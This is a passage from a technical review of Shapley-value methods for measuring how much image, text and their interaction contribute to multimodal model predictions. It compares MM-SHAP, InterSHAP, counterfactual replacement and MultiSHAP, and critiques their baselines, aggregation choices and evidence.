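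On VALSE, a benchmark of captions with one phrase altered, each model's MM-SHAP share varied by only 1 to 5 points between types of alteration, while its accuracy varied by 11 to 15. A version of ALBEF that rejected every caption still had a text share of 62%. Parcalabescu and Frank see this stability as an advantage because the measure doesn't depend on whether the model is right. But a measure would also be stable if it mostly reflected something unrelated to the model, such as how many pieces each input has.

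### How the number of pieces changes the share

Suppose a model outputs 1 only if it has the whole picture and the whole question, and 0 otherwise. Every piece is then equally necessary, so with $n_I$ patches and $n_T$ words each has a Shapley value of $1/(n_I+n_T)$, and the image share is

$$\frac{n_I}{n_I + n_T}.$$

If a model relies equally on every patch and word, the image's share for a four-word question is 50% with 4 patches, 80% with 16 and 90% with 36. Parcalabescu and Frank use more and smaller patches for longer texts to keep the numbers of patches and words similar. This convention is reasonable, but it pulls such a model's share towards 50%, so it may partly explain CLIP's 50%.

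Because the measure adds up absolute values, the image share also depends on how finely the image is divided. If the left half of a region contributes +0.3 and the right half −0.2, the region counts as 0.1 when scored whole and 0.5 when its halves are scored separately. If the only other input is a word that contributes 0.5, splitting the region raises the image share from 17% to 50%.

Sampling error also inflates an image's total. Parcalabescu and Frank write that the number of sampled inputs hardly matters for a whole dataset because errors average out, but only errors in signed values do, not those in absolute values. A patch that raises the output by 0.1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 0.1 in the rest has a true Shapley value of 0. With about 80 runs for 40 pieces, each piece gets roughly two before-and-after comparisons, and the average of two such comparisons for this patch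 has an expected absolute value of 0.05. Sixteen such patches would add 0.8 to the image's total on average, however many pictures are in the dataset.

The measured share also depends on the baseline. For the question "Is it night?", black patches are evidence for "yes", so they are not a neutral baseline. When a caption doesn't match the image, the model's output may be close to 0 for both the real pair and the fully masked one. The Shapley values must then add up to about 0, so the share compares positive and negative contributions that cancel. This may partly explain why LXMERT's share changed so much with random captions.

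### Shares for a generated answer

A generative model has a separate set of Shapley values for each token it writes. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, first scale the values for each answer token $t$ so that their absolute values add up to 1, and then average over all $T$ tokens:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad \phi_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t.$$

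The text and image shares follow from these averages as before.

The scaling gives every token of the answer the same weight. Suppose the image contributes 0.72 and the prompt 0.08 to the probability of "Pomeranian", and they contribute 0.002 and 0.018 to the probability of the full stop after it. The image share is 90% for the first token and 10% for the second, which averages to 50%. Adding the contributions without scaling would give 88%. Positive and negative contributions also cancel in the average, so a patch with a large positive contribution to one word and an equally large negative contribution to the next ends up with a contribution of zero.

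Parcalabescu and Frank measured how much text and images contribute in four open models with 7 billion parameters each, including two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. They used three datasets with free-form answers and nine with multiple choice. In every task, the text contributed more than the image. The image contributed more when the models explained an answer than when they gave it, and this difference was larger when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

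Generative models have been described as relying heavily on text, and encoders as more balanced. But the text given to a generative model includes instructions. If a prompt asks for "A" or "B", hiding that instruction will make "A" improbable whatever the picture shows, and this effect is counted as a contribution from the text. An encoder such as CLIP receives no instructions, so the difference in how much text appears to contribute may come partly from the format of the task.

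When asked whether a picture and a sentence matched, BakLLaVA, one of the models tested, rejected every pair, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. In that sense it ignored the picture. But it picked the right caption 83% of the time when it saw the correct and altered versions side by side. A single figure for each modality's share of the model's output would hide this difference between tasks.

### Treating each modality as one piece

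InterSHAP (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*) keeps each modality whole, which avoids choosing how finely to divide the inputs. It also measures the interaction between modalities separately, which additive scores can't do. With an image and a text, the effects of each modality alone are $\Phi_I = v(I) - v(\varnothing)$ and $\Phi_T = v(T) - v(\varnothing)$, where $v$ is again the output with only those inputs present, and the interaction is $\Phi_{IT}$. The interaction share is $|\Phi_{IT}|$ divided by the sum of all three absolute values. This share is 100% for a model that needs both inputs, 0% for one that adds up their evidence, and 33% for one that can use either. For a whole dataset, InterSHAP averages each signed term over all cases before taking its absolute value.

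They tested the measure on artificial data, with about 100 numbers per modality. In one task, a single modality determined the label. In another, each modality encoded one bit, and the label was 1 if exactly one of the bits was 1, so neither modality was any use alone. They measured both the exact rule and a small neural network trained on the data:

| Task | Interaction share, exact rule | Interaction share, network |
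|---|---|---|
| One modality decides | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Both modalities needed | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Same information in both | – | 38.6% |
| No information in either | – | 57.8% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that InterSHAP works for two modalities. Nobody knows the correct value for the third row. The measured value is close to the 33% expected for a model that can use either input, but the average interaction was positive, whereas that model's is negative. So two networks that combine their inputs in opposite ways can have similar interaction shares.

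The last row shows how InterSHAP differs from accuracy-based measures. EMAP, introduced in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020), replaces a model with an additive approximation and checks how much accuracy falls. EMAP does detect interactions that matter for accuracy, which fell from nearly perfect to about chance on an artificial task that required them. On Wenderoth and colleagues' data without information, accuracy barely fell. The InterSHAP and EMAP results can both be right, because the network combined its inputs in a way that didn't improve its accuracy.

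Evidence for more than two modalities is weaker. When all modalities were needed, the network's interaction share fell from 98.0% with two to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues suggest that the task itself requires less interaction as modalities are added, since two bits equal to 1 already determine the label, and that the network learned the task less well. By our calculation, the exact rule scores about 92% with three modalities and 88% with four, if each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and a hidden modality is averaged over both values. The task explains most of the drop from two modalities to three, but only a small part of the drop from three to four. The network's weaker learning may explain the rest, though InterSHAP measures only pairwise interactions and may miss some of the interaction among four modalities.

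An average can also hide exceptions. On a network that classifies blood-forming cells by their RNA and proteins, the interaction share averaged only 1.9%. But for the rarest cell type, which made up 97 of 7,132 cells, the predicted probability exceeded its baseline by 0.52, and the interaction accounted for 0.45 of that.

The formula also varies between papers, which adds to the confusion. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) applies the measure to brain-tumour patients and gives a worked example in which the output is 0 with neither input, 0.4 with one alone, 0.6 with the other alone, and 1.05 with both. It reports an interaction share of 2.4% because it counts only half of the interaction. By Wenderoth and colleagues' definition, the share is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%.

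### Replacing a modality with a counterfactual

InterSHAP needs a stand-in for the missing modality, such as an average input. Hasić and colleagues use their edited image-text pairs instead. After the search has found a pair that changes the predicted class, they score four inputs: the original pair, the edited pair, the original image with the edited text, and the edited image with the original text. The score is the log-odds of the original prediction,

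$$\log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is its probability. The edited pair takes the place of "neither modality", and the three terms have the same form as in InterSHAP. If the search finds several edited pairs, the method averages over them.

This makes the baseline more realistic, but it also makes the shares depend on the search. Suppose a model needs both the image and the text, and the search flips its prediction by changing only the image. The edited text is identical to the original, so the text and the interaction both get 0 and the image gets 100%. A search that changed only the text would have given the text 100%. Averaging over several different edits reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it, and Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions depend on how the search is set up.

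They compared their method with others on two classifiers built from Gemma 3. Each input paired a picture of a coloured digit with a text record containing an unrelated number. One classifier had learned to report the digit in the picture, and the other the number in the text, so it is known which modality determines each classifier's answer. A method is counted as correct if it gives that modality more credit than the other.

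| Method | Image share, image classifier | Hits | Text share, text classifier | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 83.9% | 94.3% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 99.7% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28.0% | 64.6% | 97.0% |
| EAGLE | 55.9% | 67.7% | 69.3% | 93.7% |
| MultiViz | 51.7% | 57.3% | 73.5% | 100% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Counterfactual replacement | 87.7% | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |

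KernelSHAP is a common way to estimate Shapley values from masked inputs. MM-SHAP assigned the text 55% of the credit when the classifier relied on the image and 65% when it relied on the text, so completely reversing what the classifier used changed the share by only ten points. This is one test, run by researchers with a competing method, and a ten-point change may not mean the same thing for CLIP or ALBEF. But it shows that a share near 50% is not evidence that a model uses both modalities equally.

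Gradient times input overstates the image's contribution for both classifiers, while MM-SHAP overstates the text's. The two most accurate methods treat each modality as one piece, so they don't add up the absolute values of many small contributions, which probably explains much of their advantage.

Counterfactual replacement was no better than InterSHAP at finding the decisive modality or flagging unusual predictions. For the digits and X-rays with planted cues, Hasić and colleagues ranked inputs by how far their modality shares departed from the classifier's usual pattern. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Counterfactual replacement scored 0.987 on digits and 1.000 on X-rays, InterSHAP scored 0.985 and 1.000, and MM-SHAP scored 0.44 and 0.36. The digit and X-ray groups contained at most 15 inputs each, so the difference between the top two methods is not meaningful. An advantage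 of counterfactual replacement is that it also shows the user which edit changes the prediction.

In the multiple-choice test on Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, the image share was 42% and the text share 30% for the cases with the shortest descriptions. For those with the longest, the image share was 16% and the text share 53%. Hasić and colleagues say that the method correctly measures a shift towards text. The shift is plausible, but nobody tested it by shortening the description of the same case, and the true shares are not known for any of the 47 cases. The interaction share was between 28% and 38%, which an ordinary split between image and text would not have shown.

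### From pair scores to datasets

At the other extreme, MultiSHAP computes an interaction for every pair of an image patch and a word. Wang and Wang summarise each example with a "synergy ratio", the sum of its positive interactions divided by the sum of the absolute values of all its interactions. They calculated this ratio for 500 examples from each of four datasets, using CLIP, ViLT and a model that diagnoses genetic syndromes from faces.

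The average ratio was 0.515 for everyday questions, 0.517 for diagnosis, and 0.558 and 0.537 for two sets of photographs with captions. If the interactions were pure noise, positive and negative ones would balance and the ratio would be 0.5. The first two results are too close to 0.5 to show much about how the models combine images and text. Noise in the estimates could also be obscuring a stronger pattern.

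Wang and Wang find more support in a comparison of three syndromes. The ratio was 0.61 for the syndrome with the most distinctive facial features, 0.59 for the next and 0.54 for the least distinctive. This order fits the idea that a distinctive face gives the model more to combine with the question, but with only three syndromes it could be due to chance.

Wang and Wang state that their experiments confirm that MultiSHAP is faithful, but their evidence consists of these averages and selected examples. The most persuasive examples compare correct and incorrect captions for the same image. For an image of a baby holding a banana, the correct caption produced mostly positive interactions around the banana, with a ratio of 0.57. When they changed the banana to a watermelon in the caption, the interactions there turned negative and the ratio fell to 0.47. A pair about onions and watermelons gave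 similar results. Wang and Wang didn't remove the highest-scoring pairs to see whether the output changed as predicted, and they didn't test MultiSHAP on a task with a known interaction, as Wenderoth and colleagues did with their method.

The choice of target score causes a further problem for wrong answers. The paper describes the target as the score of the model's answer, but then defines it as the score of the true answer. In one example, ViLT gave "orange" as the colour of a white bottle top, and Wang and Wang attribute the error to positive interactions with colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge. That explanation makes sense if the target was the score for "orange", but if it was the score for "white", those interactions supported the correct answer.

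### Audio, more modalities and long answers

In principle, InterSHAP can take any number of modalities, but each one doubles the number of combinations to evaluate, so ten modalities would need 1,024 per case. *MSCR* (2026) uses it on classifiers that take audio and video, and reports that a new training method raised the interaction share in all three settings tested. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports increases from 5.8% to 7.3% on UR-FUNNY, a dataset for detecting humour in filmed talks, and from 1.3% to 2.5% on hospital records. Both papers present the increase as a sign that the model combines its inputs better. However, the measure ignores whether an interaction is positive or negative, so more redundancy between the inputs could also raise it.

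None of these studies measured a model that takes a recording as input and answers in sentences. Of the measures above, only Parcalabescu and Frank's extended version averages over every token of a long answer, and it has the same problem as MM-SHAP with counting pieces. InterSHAP requires only one number per run, so it could be used with the log-probability of a fixed answer. For a description of several sentences, a single share would still mix statements that came from the picture with statements that came from the prompt. EAGLE's measure of how much each word depends on the picture would separate them, but it doesn't divide the credit among the words of the prompt.

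Even a correct share doesn't show which parts of an input mattered. Hasić and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that diagnosed a collapsed lung, although the report ruled it out. The shares were 86.8% for the X-ray, 12% for the report and 1.2% for their interaction. The classifier had relied on a tube visible in the X-ray, and when the search edited the tube out, the diagnosis changed to fluid around the lung. The image share could have been just as high if the classifier had relied on the lung itself, so a high share might wrongly reassure a doctor.
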